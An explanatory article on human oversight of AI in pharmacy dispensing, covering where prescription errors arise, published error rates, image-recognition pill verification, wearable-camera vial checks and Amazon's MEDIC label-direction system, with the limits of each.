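# Human oversight of AI in medication dispensing and prescription error detection

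## How a prescription is checked and where errors arise

Dispensing medication means preparing and labelling the medicine a prescriber has ordered and giving it to the patient. Pharmacists check both that the patient receives what the prescriber ordered and that the order suits the patient. Pharmacies and hospitals now use artificial intelligence for parts of both checks. Some systems compare a photograph of the pills with the label, and others check the prescription for a dose or drug combination that could do harm. Human oversight here means that a pharmacist or another professional sees the software's result and can reject it.

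Small error rates matter because the volumes are so large. English pharmacies dispensed 1.01 billion items in 2019, according to Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft (2022), in *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, so one error per thousand items would mean a million errors a year. Medication errors in England, counting every stage of care, cause an estimated 712 deaths a year and contribute to another 1,708, as Bone (2026) notes in *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?*

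### From the order to the handover

Metoprolol succinate, a long-acting blood pressure tablet, shares half its name with metoprolol tartrate, the immediate-release form. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analysed reports of wrong-drug errors and found that eight of the eleven involving metoprolol were mix-ups between these two forms.

The prescriber usually picks the drug, dose and route from on-screen menus, and may click the tartrate entry one line away by mistake. That would be a prescribing error, a fault in the prescription itself. Other examples are a dose too high for a patient with failing kidneys, or two drugs that interact. Alerts in the prescribing software are the first check for these errors, and the pharmacist's clinical review is the second.

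Staff enter the order into the pharmacy's computer, which prints the label. They can mistakenly enter "twice a day" instead of "once a day", or put the order in the record of another patient with the same surname. The pharmacist should catch this by comparing the entry with the original order. Friesner, Scott and colleagues (2011), in *Do remote community telepharmacies have higher medication error rates*, collected reports of mistakes from 22 community pharmacies in North Dakota between 2005 and 2008. Staff made 70% of the mistakes during data entry and 24% while filling the container, and the most common entry mistake was wrong directions. In the seven years of reports covered by *Quality-related events reported by community pharmacies in Nova Scotia* (2018), data entry again ranked ahead of preparation, and prescribing ranked last. Sending prescriptions electronically does not necessarily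 reduce errors. In one comparison that Campbell, Patel and colleagues (2018) include in their *Systematic review and meta-analysis of community pharmacy error rates in the USA*, electronic and control prescriptions had the same dispensing error rate, 3.4%.

In clinical review, the pharmacist considers whether the patient should have the medicine at all, given their age, other medicines, allergies and, if the pharmacy knows it, diagnosis. This review typically fails because nobody looks up an interaction or a child's dose. Later checks compare the container with the prescription, so they cannot catch a mistake in the prescription itself. If the prescriber selected the tartrate form of a drug by mistake and the pharmacist misses it, the patient gets the wrong drug even when the pharmacy fills the prescription correctly.

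Next, a technician or a robot fills the prescription by taking a stock bottle, counting tablets into a vial and attaching the label. The classic mistake is picking the neighbouring bottle, which pharmacies usually check for with a barcode scan. Tsuji, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the thinking process of pharmacists in response to changes*, asked twelve hospital pharmacists to find drugs on a projected shelf of 55 while a device tracked their eyes. When two strengths of the same drug were side by side, the pharmacists made errors in 2.8% of picks with photographs of the tablets on the shelf and 11.1% without them. These rates represent one error and four errors respectively, each out of 36 picks, which is too few to estimate how much the photographs helped. But the same pharmacists made no errors in four layouts without the other strength alongside.

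Medication verification is the pharmacist's final check that the filled container matches the prescription. Some North Dakota pharmacies have only a technician on site, and a pharmacist in another town supervises by video. The technician shows the pharmacist the signed prescription, the printed label, the stock bottle and the bottle the patient will take home, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. In data from Friesner and colleagues, the final check caught about 65% of all reported mistakes, and patients discovered 12.6%.

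The final check can also fail. Ashour and colleagues had seven experienced pharmacists go through the dispensing process action by action and identify what could go wrong. The pharmacists listed 88 potential errors, including 28 in the final check and 28 in producing the label. The most common kind was failing to perform a check. The pharmacists attributed skipped actions mostly to distraction and interruption. These are expert predictions, not counts of actual errors, though they fit the reporting data on labels.

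Staff can hand a correctly filled bag to the wrong person. The pharmacists in that exercise thought that staff occasionally fail to check the bag label and that this could be life-threatening. Staff confirm the patient's identity at handover, and a pharmacist who opens the bottle and asks the patient to explain how to take the tablets can also check the contents again. On a hospital ward, a nurse may still notice a mistake after this, but Campbell and colleagues point out that at home the patient is the last person who can catch one.

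### Near-misses as a stand-in for harm

A dispensing error is a mismatch between the prescription and what the pharmacy hands out, whether in the drug, strength, quantity or label. A near-miss is an error that someone catches and corrects before the medicine reaches the patient.

Safety researchers count near-misses because harm is too rare to study in any one pharmacy. Canadian Healthcare Network reports an analysis of 185 incidents at central fill pharmacies, which prepare prescriptions in bulk for other pharmacies. Only 2% of the incidents harmed a patient, all mildly. Near-misses are far more common and often share root causes with the errors that reach patients, as Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow*. For example, a technician who repeatedly picks the wrong metoprolol will cause many near-misses before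 a patient takes the wrong tablet.

A near-miss enters the statistics only if someone records it, so a pharmacy with many reports may be careless, or it may have good checkers and an honest culture. Reporting rules also differ. Ontario requires community pharmacies to report both errors and near-misses, according to *Medication errors in community pharmacies* (Ledlie, Gomes and colleagues, 2022), while the Finnish register used in *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020* (Mäkinen, Holmström and colleagues, 2024) relies on voluntary reports. Differences in the number of reports therefore can't be read as differences in safety.

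A fall in near-misses can be misleading, as it was in North Dakota. In the eight ordinary pharmacies that Friesner and colleagues used for comparison, near-misses fell from 0.61% of prescriptions in the first year to 0.53% in the fourth, while errors discovered by patients rose from 0.08% to 0.20%. Staff therefore caught 88% of the known errors in the first year and 73% in the fourth. Either the checks got worse or staff stopped logging what they caught, and the data can't show which. Neither rate includes errors that no one noticed.

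### How often errors happen

Two figures circulate for the dispensing error rate, and they differ sixfold.

The lower rate is 0.25%, or 278 wrong drugs, strengths or labels in 109,558 prescriptions. Lester, Li and colleagues (2021) cite it in *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model*, from a 2012 study of rural North Dakota pharmacies by David Scott and others. Pharmacy Times' *Rural Telepharmacies Do Not Have Higher Error Rates* (2012) reports that staff at 24 sites recorded 1,526 events of every type. They caught 1,276 before the medicine left the pharmacy, and only 250 came to light afterwards. At least 28 of the 278 errors must therefore have been near-misses, and probably many more. The same data give a rate of 1.4% for all reported events and 0.23% for those that reached a patient.

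The higher figure, near 1.5%, comes from pooled reviews. Campbell and colleagues combined nine US studies of community and outpatient pharmacies, covering 1,461,128 prescriptions, and found an error rate of 1.5%. They counted any deviation from the written prescription as an error, but excluded prescribing errors and did not grade severity.

The error rates behind that average vary widely, mostly because researchers looked for errors in different ways. Investigators who posed as customers found errors in 37% of prescriptions. Observers inside the pharmacy found them in 1.8%, reviewers of records in 0.5%, and staff who logged their own errors in 0.1%. The 37% figure is too high for ordinary practice because one of the two undercover studies used prescriptions designed to provoke mistakes. Another study supplied 97% of the pooled prescriptions but searched only for swaps between drugs with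 similar names. It found 43 in 1.42 million prescriptions, or 0.003% (the review misprints this as 0.00003%). Without that study, the pooled rate rises to 2.5%.

Um and colleagues (2024), in *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy*, estimated a worldwide error rate of 1.6% from 62 studies, almost the same as the US community figure. The match is partly luck, because most of the studies took place in hospitals. Their individual results ranged from 0 to 33.3%. Most studies divided errors by items dispensed, but some divided by doses and some by patients, and *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service* identifies the choice of denominator as the largest source of the spread. For example, if a patient collects ten medicines and one is wrong, the error rate is 10% per item and 100% per patient.

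Differences in how studies define an error also widen the range of reported rates. *Medication Errors in the Southeast Asian Countries* lists four studies with dispensing error rates between 14% and 35%. One of them counted improper mixing and use of the wrong diluent, errors that cannot occur in a shop that dispenses only boxed tablets.

The observers' figure of just under 2% is probably the best of these for an ordinary community pharmacy, and Campbell and colleagues recommend observation for future work. The figure may still be a little low because people tend to take more care when someone is watching, as Friesner and colleagues note about one-day observation studies.

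Both reviews cover errors that remain after the pharmacy has finished with a medicine. A machine that checks filled vials inspects a wider set of errors, including misfills that the pharmacist would have caught anyway. There is little evidence on how often errors occur at that stage. The North Dakota pharmacies reported 394 filling mistakes in 170,424 prescriptions (0.23%), but the true number must be higher because staff reported only the mistakes they found. A hospital dispensary that evaluated its final check in *The road to safer dispensing* logged 106 errors in 38,781 items (0.27%) during 2023. Wrong instructions were the most common error there too.

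### Checks that predate machine learning

Prescribing software can prevent some errors through its defaults. Wang (2026), in *Immediate reductions, uncertain durability*, followed outpatient prescribing at a Chinese hospital for 46 months. Partway through, the hospital began to pre-fill conservative doses and moved the recommended route of administration to the top of the menu. Route errors immediately fell by 46% and dose errors by 39%. Both then rose, route errors by about 2.5% a month and dose errors by about 1%. It is unclear whether prescribers had grown used to the defaults, because the study had no comparison group and the evidence for this weakened when Wang adjusted for seasonal variation.

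Pharmacies use barcode scanning to check the filling step. Every stock bottle carries a code for its exact product, and the scanner compares it with the code on the prescription label. If the technician has picked up tartrate instead of succinate, the system flags the mismatch. But the scan checks only the stock bottle, so a technician can still scan the right bottle and then count from the wrong one, or attach the label to another patient's vial. Busy staff also find ways to get past the scanner without doing the check. Lester and colleagues cite a 2015 hospital study in which barcode scanning did not change the number of errors but shifted their type from wrong ingredients to wrong strengths and quantities.

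Results from automated pharmacies are mixed. The most favourable come from a 2,202-bed Taiwanese hospital that Yu and colleagues studied from 2017 to 2023. The hospital introduced computerised medicine cabinets, then barcodes, then drawers that unlock only for the drug whose label the pharmacist has scanned. Reported dispensing errors fell from 0.0063% to 0.0014% of orders. The cabinets and locking drawers account for nearly all of the drop. Barcodes lowered the rate only from 0.0038% to 0.0035%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

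Even the starting rate in Taiwan was some 250 times lower than the worldwide average, which reflects incident reporting more than the accuracy of Taiwanese pharmacists. The hospital also had no control group, so a change in reporting could explain part of the fall. An earlier US study of automated dispensing machines, which Friesner and colleagues summarise, found significantly fewer errors in one of two pharmacies and no significant change in the other.

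The oldest safeguard is a check by a second person. If two checkers each miss one misfill in ten and work independently, together they will miss only one in a hundred. But independence is hard to arrange, because the second checker sees the same label and the same look-alike tablets, and may look less carefully at a vial that a colleague has already passed. In the North Dakota reports, a partner's check caught 6% of mistakes, and about 10% at the remote sites, where no pharmacist was in the room.

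Rule-based alerts are the main automatic check on the prescription itself. The software holds tables of interactions, allergies, duplicate drugs and dose limits, and it shows a warning whenever a new order matches an entry. This is decision support, in which the software advises and the professional decides. The rules reliably flag listed interactions but account poorly for the patient's context. For example, a warning about two drugs will appear even if the patient has taken both for ten years under close monitoring, and again at the next renewal.

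Doctors override up to 95% of prescribing alerts in some studies. An override is often the right decision, so this figure doesn't measure harm, but it does show that most alerts change little. The danger is alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many irrelevant ones, because a serious warning is displayed in the same way as the rest. Better design can help. *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* (Marshall, 2026) reports a British government-funded study which found that well-integrated tools in primary care can cut errors significantly, and that the most successful set-ups combined several components.

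### How to measure a check

Three numbers measure how well any check works, whether a person or a machine performs it. In an invented example, a pharmacy checks 1,000 prescriptions, 20 of which contain an error.

| | Contains an error | Is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the check flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of correct prescriptions that it leaves alone, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that point to a real error, here 18 of 67, or 27%. Despite the high sensitivity and specificity, almost three in four flags the pharmacist reviews are false alarms, and that share rises as errors become rarer.

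Sensitivity is the relevant measure when the concern is missed errors, and a high accuracy figure can hide poor sensitivity. A check that flagged nothing would miss every error but still classify 980 of these 1,000 prescriptions correctly, for an accuracy of 98%. As a human benchmark, Lester and colleagues cite a simulated verification task in which people working without software caught between 88% and 94% of the wrongly filled prescriptions. That was a laboratory task, and a tired pharmacist facing interruptions may do worse.

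### Two kinds of AI

The AI that pharmacies add to these older checks comes in two forms. Developers train a narrow system for one task. Lester and colleagues, for example, trained one to identify the product in a filled vial from a photograph. Such a model might distinguish succinate from tartrate by the tablet's appearance, but it has no information about the patient and cannot judge whether either drug is suitable. A general-purpose language model is trained on a broad body of text, and a pharmacist can ask it to review a prescription even though it was not built for that task. It can process the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines together, which a table of rules handles badly. It can also produce a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, such as an interaction that does not exist. With both kinds, the pharmacist has to decide how far to trust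 the output and may show automation bias by following it over their own correct judgement.

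## Image recognition that checks the medicine in the container

To verify a filled vial, a pharmacist compares the pills inside with a reference image of the product on the label. An image model can do this check from a photograph. Much of the published detail on such models comes from a University of Michigan group, which has described its models and their errors in papers since 2021.

### From photograph to verdict

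The Michigan group obtained its photographs from a US mail-order pharmacy where a robot counts the pills into each vial, labels it, photographs the contents from above and caps it. The robot also weighs the contents, and staff get an alert if the weight falls outside set limits.

Each photograph came with the product's National Drug Code, the number that identifies a medicine in the United States. Lester and colleagues dropped the last two digits, which describe only the package. The other nine identify the manufacturer, ingredient, strength and dosage form. The 25 mg and 50 mg tablets of a drug therefore have different codes, and so do two manufacturers' versions of the same tablet.

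The model is a neural network, a long chain of calculations that converts the pixels of a photograph into a score for every product code in its training data. The group's first model was ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. They trained it on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, then adjusted it with the pharmacy's images. They did not use text-recognition software to read the imprint, the letters and numbers stamped on each tablet, because the pills overlap and the lighting varies.

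A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three products become probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The model's prediction is the product with the highest probability.

The software then compares the predicted code with the code on the prescription and reports a match or a mismatch. If it reports a mismatch, the pharmacist should look again.

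The model receives no information about which product to expect, so if it misidentifies correct pills, the pharmacist gets a false alarm. The software can still catch a wrong fill when the model misidentifies the pills, because it reports a mismatch unless the prediction happens to be the product on the label. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), the software correctly advised rejecting 22 of the 24 misfilled vials chosen for the test, including three whose contents the model had misidentified.

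### Accuracy on the robot's photographs

For the 2021 study, the group used 70% of its 432,974 photographs to train the model and 15% to decide when to stop training. It tested the model on the rest, 65,274 images of 345 products from 73 manufacturers. The model predicted the right product for 99.1% of these images.

The paper's abstract gives a different figure, 98.5%, an average across products. For each product code, the group calculated how often the model was right when it predicted that code, then averaged the results. A product with one test image counts as much as a product with 1,817, so poor results on rare medicines lower this average more than they lower the accuracy per image.

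Lester and colleagues compared these results with older studies in which pharmacists working without software were right between 95.7% and 99.7% of the time. The comparison is loose because those pharmacists could look at the actual pills. It was still unknown how well people do from photographs alone.

The group's later model uses a deeper network, ResNet-34, and covers 352 products. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, report that 98.5% of its predictions were correct overall, compared with 99.1% for the earlier model. The later model also measures how uncertain each prediction is.

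Even at this accuracy, most flags would be false alarms. The average community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, according to figures cited by Lester, Rowell and colleagues. At that volume, the later model would misidentify about 19 correct fills a week. If staff misfilled 0.23% of vials, the rate the North Dakota pharmacies reported, there would be about three real misfills. Even if the model caught all three, about six in seven flags would be false. A pharmacist could probably manage the roughly three needless checks a day, provided the model is as accurate at a pharmacy counter as it was on the robot's photographs.

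It is less clear how many of the three misfills the model would catch. The group tested the model on vials that the robot had filled, and took the code on record as the correct answer. The test therefore measures how well the model identifies pills. The model's sensitivity to misfills depends on which pills people mix up and whether it confuses the same ones.

### Measuring uncertainty with dropout

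A network's probabilities can be misleading, because it may give 90% to one product when a slightly different network would have chosen another. The Michigan group's later model tests for this with dropout. Developers normally use dropout only in training, where it switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step to keep the network from depending on a few of them. The Michigan group left it on after training, so different units are off each time the model processes the same photograph, and the probabilities vary slightly.

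The model processes each photograph 50 times and averages the probabilities for each product. The product with the highest average is the prediction, and that average is the confidence. The invented example below uses four runs instead of 50 and two similar-looking strengths of the antidepressant paroxetine. The small remaining probability in each run goes to other products.

| Run | Clear photo: 40 mg | Clear photo: 30 mg | Blurred photo: 40 mg | Blurred photo: 30 mg |
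|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The model predicts 40 mg for both photographs. If the label also says 40 mg, the software reports a match with 96% confidence for the clear photograph and 60% for the blurred one. The pharmacist should open the vial in the blurred photograph, because two of the four runs on it favoured 30 mg. If the model had made only the first run, it would have reported 90% confidence and the pharmacist would not have seen that the runs disagreed.

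The group's display shows the pharmacist a histogram of the 50 predictions, alongside ticks or crosses for four features of the pill: imprint, colour, shape and score line. *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* describes how the group developed the prototype with advice from pharmacists. The group has since run experiments on how pharmacists respond to the prototype's advice.

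A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. The 2021 model, which did not use dropout in this way, gave figures that were too low. When its confidence was between 70% and 80%, it was right 89% of the time.

Because dropout measures confidence by how much the runs agree, it can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer. All 50 runs use the same photograph and a network with the same training, so if the training images were misleading, the runs can agree on the same mistake.

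### Pills that look alike

Of the 345 products in the 2021 test, 38% were white, and more than half of the tablets were round. Many products therefore differ only in size and imprint. In a pile of pills, some imprints face down and others are partly covered, and size is hard to judge without something for scale.

The 2021 model misidentified 571 images. Lester and colleagues excluded 35 that did not properly show a vial's contents and looked for patterns in the other 536. In 67% of these errors, the predicted product had the same colour and shape as the real one. In 19%, the two products also came from the same manufacturer and had similar imprints, usually because they were two strengths of one drug. For example, one manufacturer's 30 mg and 40 mg paroxetine tablets are both round and blue with an M on one side, and the other side is marked N3 on the 30 mg tablet and N4 on the 40 mg. The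 model's average accuracy for products in this group was only 15.8%.

Generic medicines from different manufacturers can look alike too. In 24% of the errors, the two products came from different companies but had the same colour and shape and similar imprints. Confusing two companies' versions of the same drug would rarely harm anyone, but the model also confused different drugs. It identified amiodarone, which controls heart rhythm, as the gout medicine allopurinol in 21 of 31 images. A pharmacy using this model would get a false alarm on about two in three correct amiodarone fills. Worse, if a technician put the same tablets into a vial labelled for that allopurinol product, the software would probably report a match.

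The later model also confuses products that look alike. Kim and colleagues selected 300 images for their 2026 experiment, including many that the model got wrong so that pharmacists would encounter enough errors. In 93% of the wrong predictions, the model had confused products of the same colour and shape. In another 5% the products differed in shape, and in 2% they differed in colour. The group had left out blurry photographs, which may partly explain why the share is higher than in 2021, so 93% is not an estimate of the rate in everyday use.

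People and image models tend to confuse the same pills. In a test by Tsuji and colleagues, hospital pharmacists picked the wrong drug when two strengths were side by side on the shelf. If a technician takes the 30 mg bottle instead of the 40 mg, the image model has to distinguish the pills it most often confuses, so its sensitivity to real misfills is likely to be lower than its overall accuracy suggests. A barcode scan can distinguish the two strengths however similar the tablets look, because their codes differ. The two checks work well together because the photograph can reveal the error when a technician scans one bottle and counts from another.

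US regulations require an imprint on tablets and capsules, but China had no such rule when *Comparison of RetinaNet, SSD, and YOLO v3 for real-time pill identification* (2021) appeared. Hospital pharmacies in China unpack tablets to dispense them to inpatients, and pharmacists had to throw away loose pills they could not identify. An image model would not help distinguish unmarked tablets of the same size, shape and colour.

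### Rare products, new manufacturers and mixed vials

The number of photographs per product ranged from 3 to 12,105, with a median of 540. Three photographs are too few for a network to learn how a tablet looks from different angles or in different piles. Products with so few photographs also barely affect the overall accuracy, so a model could fail on all of them and still score above 98%. To judge how well the model recognizes a particular medicine, a pharmacy needs the result for that medicine.

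The model cannot correctly identify a product that is missing from its training data, because softmax divides 100% among the products it was trained on, with no option for "none of these". Pharmacies change suppliers often, and a new manufacturer's version of a familiar drug can have a different colour, shape and imprint. Until the developers collect photographs of it and retrain the model, the software will flag correct fills of that product as mismatches. The model's confidence may be low, which would warn the pharmacist, but if the new tablet resembles another product, the model may identify it as that product with high confidence.

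Mixed contents are even harder to detect. The Michigan models give one product code for the whole photograph. If a few tablets from the previous prescription are left in a counting tray and end up in the next vial, most of the pills are correct and the model may well report a match. Stray tablets at the bottom of the vial do not appear in the photograph. To find a single odd tablet, a model would have to locate and identify each pill separately, which Lester and colleagues considered difficult when the pills in a vial cover one another.

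### From the robot to the counter

All the Michigan photographs came from one machine, and errors were more common when an image differed even slightly from that machine's usual picture. The background was unusual in 8.2% of the 536 misidentified images, compared with only 0.4% of a random sample of 536 images that the model identified correctly. Photographs taken by a technician with a phone or a counter-top camera would vary far more in light, angle and focus.

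In *Code-Based Versus AutoML Methods for Pill Recognition in Clinical Settings*, Ashraf, Rádli and colleagues (2026) measured how much such conditions matter. They trained four systems on 26,880 photographs of 30 medicines common in Hungarian hospitals. One was YOLO11, an open-source model that locates and identifies objects in an image. The other three were commercial services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon that build a model automatically from the customer's photographs. They tested all four on new photographs taken in the same place and manner as the training images, and on photographs that clinical pharmacists took at three hospitals with their own equipment. Each of these photographs showed one pill in a compartment of a pill organiser. Another set, from a laboratory, showed several pills at once. A prediction counted as correct only if the system both located and identified the pill.

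| System | Same conditions as training | Kaposvár hospital | Komló hospital | Pécs hospital | Several pills per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11 | 81% | 81% | 79% | 65% | 44% |
| Google | 92% | 71% | 90% | 65% | 53% |
| Microsoft | 86% | 63% | 78% | 56% | 34% |
| Amazon | 85% | 71% | 78% | 21% | 42% |

Results depended as much on the hospital as on the system. All four systems did much worse in Pécs than in Komló, although the medicines were the same. Amazon's system failed to detect 74% of the pills in Pécs, though it was usually right about the ones it identified. A pharmacist using it there would have got no answer for most pills.

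More training photographs helped in some cases. YOLO11's score in Pécs rose from 23% with 1,230 images to 65% with the full set of 26,880. But Google's system did slightly worse under training conditions with the full set than with the smaller one, possibly because the service chooses a different type of model for each data set. A hospital that retrains such a system should therefore test it again before use.

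These accuracies are not comparable with the Michigan figures, because the Hungarian systems had to locate single pills in an organiser as well as identify them. But they give good reason to doubt that the 98.5% achieved on a robot's photographs would hold at a busy counter. A pharmacy could avoid much of the problem by keeping the camera, the lighting and the position of the vial constant, as the robot does.

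When the medicine stays in its blister pack, a model can identify the pack instead of the tablet. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Reducing Dispensing Errors for Patient Safety* (Ouda, Chaabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on photographs of blister packs under standard lighting. It recognised the packs accurately, but very similar packs and the narrow range of training images remained problems.

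### Counting the pills

A model that identifies the product does not check the quantity, so the mail-order robot also weighs the vial. In Japan, pharmacists can use a free phone app, Yakushimarukazuko, to count the pills on a tray from a photograph.

In *Assessment of Pitfalls in an AI-Based Pill-Counting Application*, Tanamachi, Amemiya and Tomita (2025) tested the app on three dietary supplements: a capsule, a transparent pill and a tablet. They photographed each product alone in various positions, then with different products overlapping. The app counted the capsules correctly when they were alone, but made errors with the transparent pills and failed to recognise two tablets standing upright close together. When products overlapped, it counted capsules and transparent pills correctly, but failed whenever tablets were included.

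The study identifies arrangements to avoid, but it gives no error rate and included no prescription medicines, so it cannot show how often the app would miscount in a pharmacy. Tanamachi and colleagues recommend that each pharmacy first test the app on the drugs it dispenses. Staff can also reduce the risk of miscounts by spreading the pills in a single layer before photographing them.

According to *Pitfalls of a Drug-Dispensing Audit Support System*, Japanese systems that scan the barcode and calculate the quantity from the weight sometimes give a warning when both the drug and the quantity are correct.

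### Vials and syringes in the operating room

Similar errors can happen with injectable drugs outside the pharmacy, when a clinician drawing a drug from a vial into a syringe picks up the wrong vial or uses a syringe with the wrong label. For example, a syringe labelled as the muscle relaxant rocuronium may contain the anti-nausea drug ondansetron. Operating rooms have barcode scanners to prevent this, but in a survey of 109 anaesthesia providers, the median respondent scanned or wrote down the label only 20% of the time.

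That survey appears in *A new set of eyes*, the developers' account of a system they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2024. The clinician wears a small camera on a head strap. A neural network finds the vial and the syringe in the clinician's hands, classifies the drug on each label and checks that they match. Fingers often cover the text, so the network relies on other features, such as the colour of the vial cap and the size of the containers and print. It also has to ignore vials and syringes lying on the table, according to the University of Washington's *Wearable cameras allow AI to detect medication errors*.

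The developers filmed 13 providers in 17 operating rooms at two hospitals over 55 days. In 418 drug draw-ups, the system detected vial swaps with 99.6% sensitivity and 98.8% specificity. It classified labels about as well on video from a hospital that had not supplied training data. The Michigan models have not had a comparable test, since all their photographs came from one robot.

The share of alarms that would be real depends on how common swaps are. The University of Washington estimates that 5% to 10% of drugs given involve an error, and that about a fifth of these errors involve the wrong vial or label. Swaps would then affect 1% to 2% of drugs, and roughly half of the alarms would be real. A clinician might tolerate that rate, but the alarm also has to come in time. The developers timed 212 injections and found that clinicians gave the drug an average of 9.9 seconds after picking up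 the syringe, and never in less than two seconds. The network takes less than 25 milliseconds, which leaves the clinician nearly all of that time to react.

Comparing the vial with the syringe cannot detect syringe swaps, in which the clinician picks up a correctly labelled syringe of the wrong drug. The university estimates that these swaps cause another fifth of errors.

*Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection* (Nsumba, Kaitesi and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper version in Uganda, a battery-powered camera that cost about $100 to build and needs no network connection. Clinicians wore it in eight surgical sessions and found it comfortable. The researchers tested only the hardware and its practicality, so the system's sensitivity and false alarm rate are still unknown.

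### The missing field trials

The results so far come from stored photographs, recorded video and simulated tasks. None of these studies measured whether fewer wrong medicines reached patients. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety* (Sachin and Karthikeyan, 2026) reviewed 91 studies of systems that recognise medicines, from a search that ran to September 2026. The review found little testing at outside institutions or on medicines not in the training data, and little use in live clinical settings.

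The evidence on this point is better for older technology. Yu and colleagues, for example, analysed seven years of error reports in Taiwan, though their study had no control group. A trial of image verification could include one by switching the software on at only some pharmacies. Observers could then count the errors that remain after the final check.

### Errors that a correct match cannot reveal

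Even a perfect image model would catch only some dispensing errors. Staff in North Dakota made most of their reported mistakes during data entry. If a clerk enters the wrong drug, the software compares the pills with the wrong code and reports a match. It also misses wrong directions on a label, because the vial still holds the right tablets. Sachin and Karthikeyan point out that a match does not prove the tablets are genuine either, because a counterfeit can look like the real product.

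A photograph also cannot show whether the prescription was right for the patient. NUHS (2026), the health group that runs Singapore's National University Hospital, describes a patient whose doctor prescribed metoclopramide, an anti-nausea drug, together with the antipsychotic olanzapine. Both drugs block dopamine, and the combination can cause involuntary movements. A separate prescription-checking tool flagged the order. An image model would not have flagged either drug if each container held the drug named on its label.

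## Systems trained to write label directions and to flag unusual prescriptions

A photograph of the tablets cannot show wrong directions or an unsuitable order, so developers have built other narrow systems to catch these problems by working on the prescription itself. Some turn the prescriber's instruction into the directions on the label. Others compare each order with records of past prescribing and flag any that look unusual.

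### From the prescriber's text to the label

Prescribers often write directions in abbreviations, and a pharmacy technician has to retype them in words the patient can follow. Mistakes at this step can be fatal. Arthritis patients who are prescribed methotrexate capsules, for example, take them once a week. If the technician types "once daily", the overdose can stop the patient's bone marrow from making enough blood cells. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this mistake to explain why they built MEDIC, a system that drafts label directions at Amazon Pharmacy.

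MEDIC works in three stages. Hundreds of fixed rules first expand abbreviations, correct typing errors and standardise the wording. DistilBERT, a small language model, then labels the verb, dose, route and frequency, along with five kinds of extra information, such as the reason for the medicine or the maximum dose. The model can mislabel the prescriber's words but cannot add new ones. Finally, a program fills gaps from a drug catalogue, puts the parts in a fixed order and runs safety checks.

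Pharmacy specialists labelled the parts of about 1,000 real directions to train the model. These were too few, and a model trained on them alone scored about 0.70 on F1, a measure that combines missed and wrongly labelled parts and equals 1 for a perfect result. Pais and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 artificial directions by taking sentence patterns from the real ones and filling each slot with a random value. Some made no clinical sense, but this did not matter because the model only has to copy what the prescriber wrote, including any mistakes. With the artificial directions, F1 rose above 0.99, and the model mislabelled only six of 160,484 parts. However, the test was easy because its directions came from the same generator.

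In this invented example, a painkiller prescription goes through the stages. The catalogue lists the drug as a tablet, with the verb "take" and the route "by mouth".

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Prescriber's text | 1 tab po bid for pain |
| Wording rules | 1 tablet by mouth twice daily for pain |
| Language model | Dose: 1 tablet. Route: by mouth. Frequency: twice daily. Reason: for pain |
| Catalogue fills the gap | Verb: take |
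| Suggested direction | Take 1 tablet by mouth twice daily for pain |

MEDIC shows no suggestion if the prescription fails any of five safety checks, which Pais and colleagues call guardrails. Small changes to the same example would trigger each check.

| Change to the example | Reason MEDIC stops |
|---|---|
| The prescriber writes "apply 1 tab" | A part conflicts with the catalogue |
| The prescriber writes "1 tab in the morning and 2 at bedtime" | A part has more than one value |
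| The catalogue has no verb for the drug | There is a dose but no verb |
| The prescriber leaves out "bid" | There is no frequency |
| The prescriber leaves out "1 tab" | A tablet or capsule has no dose |

The guardrails detect missing and conflicting parts, so a complete direction with a plausible but wrong value can pass. If a prescriber mistakenly wrote "once daily" for methotrexate, the model would copy it. The catalogue check could catch the error only if the catalogue listed a frequency for methotrexate, and it lists only some of the nine parts of a direction for each drug. MEDIC therefore mainly protects against transcription errors.

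### What staff still do

The technician can accept the suggestion, edit it or type a different direction. When MEDIC stops, the technician has to write the direction without a suggestion. As the technician types, MEDIC also extracts the parts of the new text and compares them with those in the prescriber's direction. If the prescription says one tablet and the technician types "take two tablets", MEDIC immediately shows a warning. This check should catch the methotrexate mistake when the technician makes it.

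Pais and colleagues tested MEDIC's warnings on 795 past direction errors that pharmacists had sent back for correction, and the system flagged 95.1% of them. Every case was an error, so the test could not measure the false alarm rate. It also excluded errors that pharmacists had missed. Performance in live use differed from the test result, but Pais and colleagues give no figure for it. They attribute the difference to unpredictable human behaviour, system limitations and poor data.

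A pharmacist still checks every prescription for the right patient, drug and directions, and for interactions with the patient's other medicines. During the live test, suggestions went into a review queue if technicians rejected or heavily edited them, or if they led to a near-miss. Quality specialists looked for the cause of each problem and corrected the catalogue or the training data, and the team then retrained the model.

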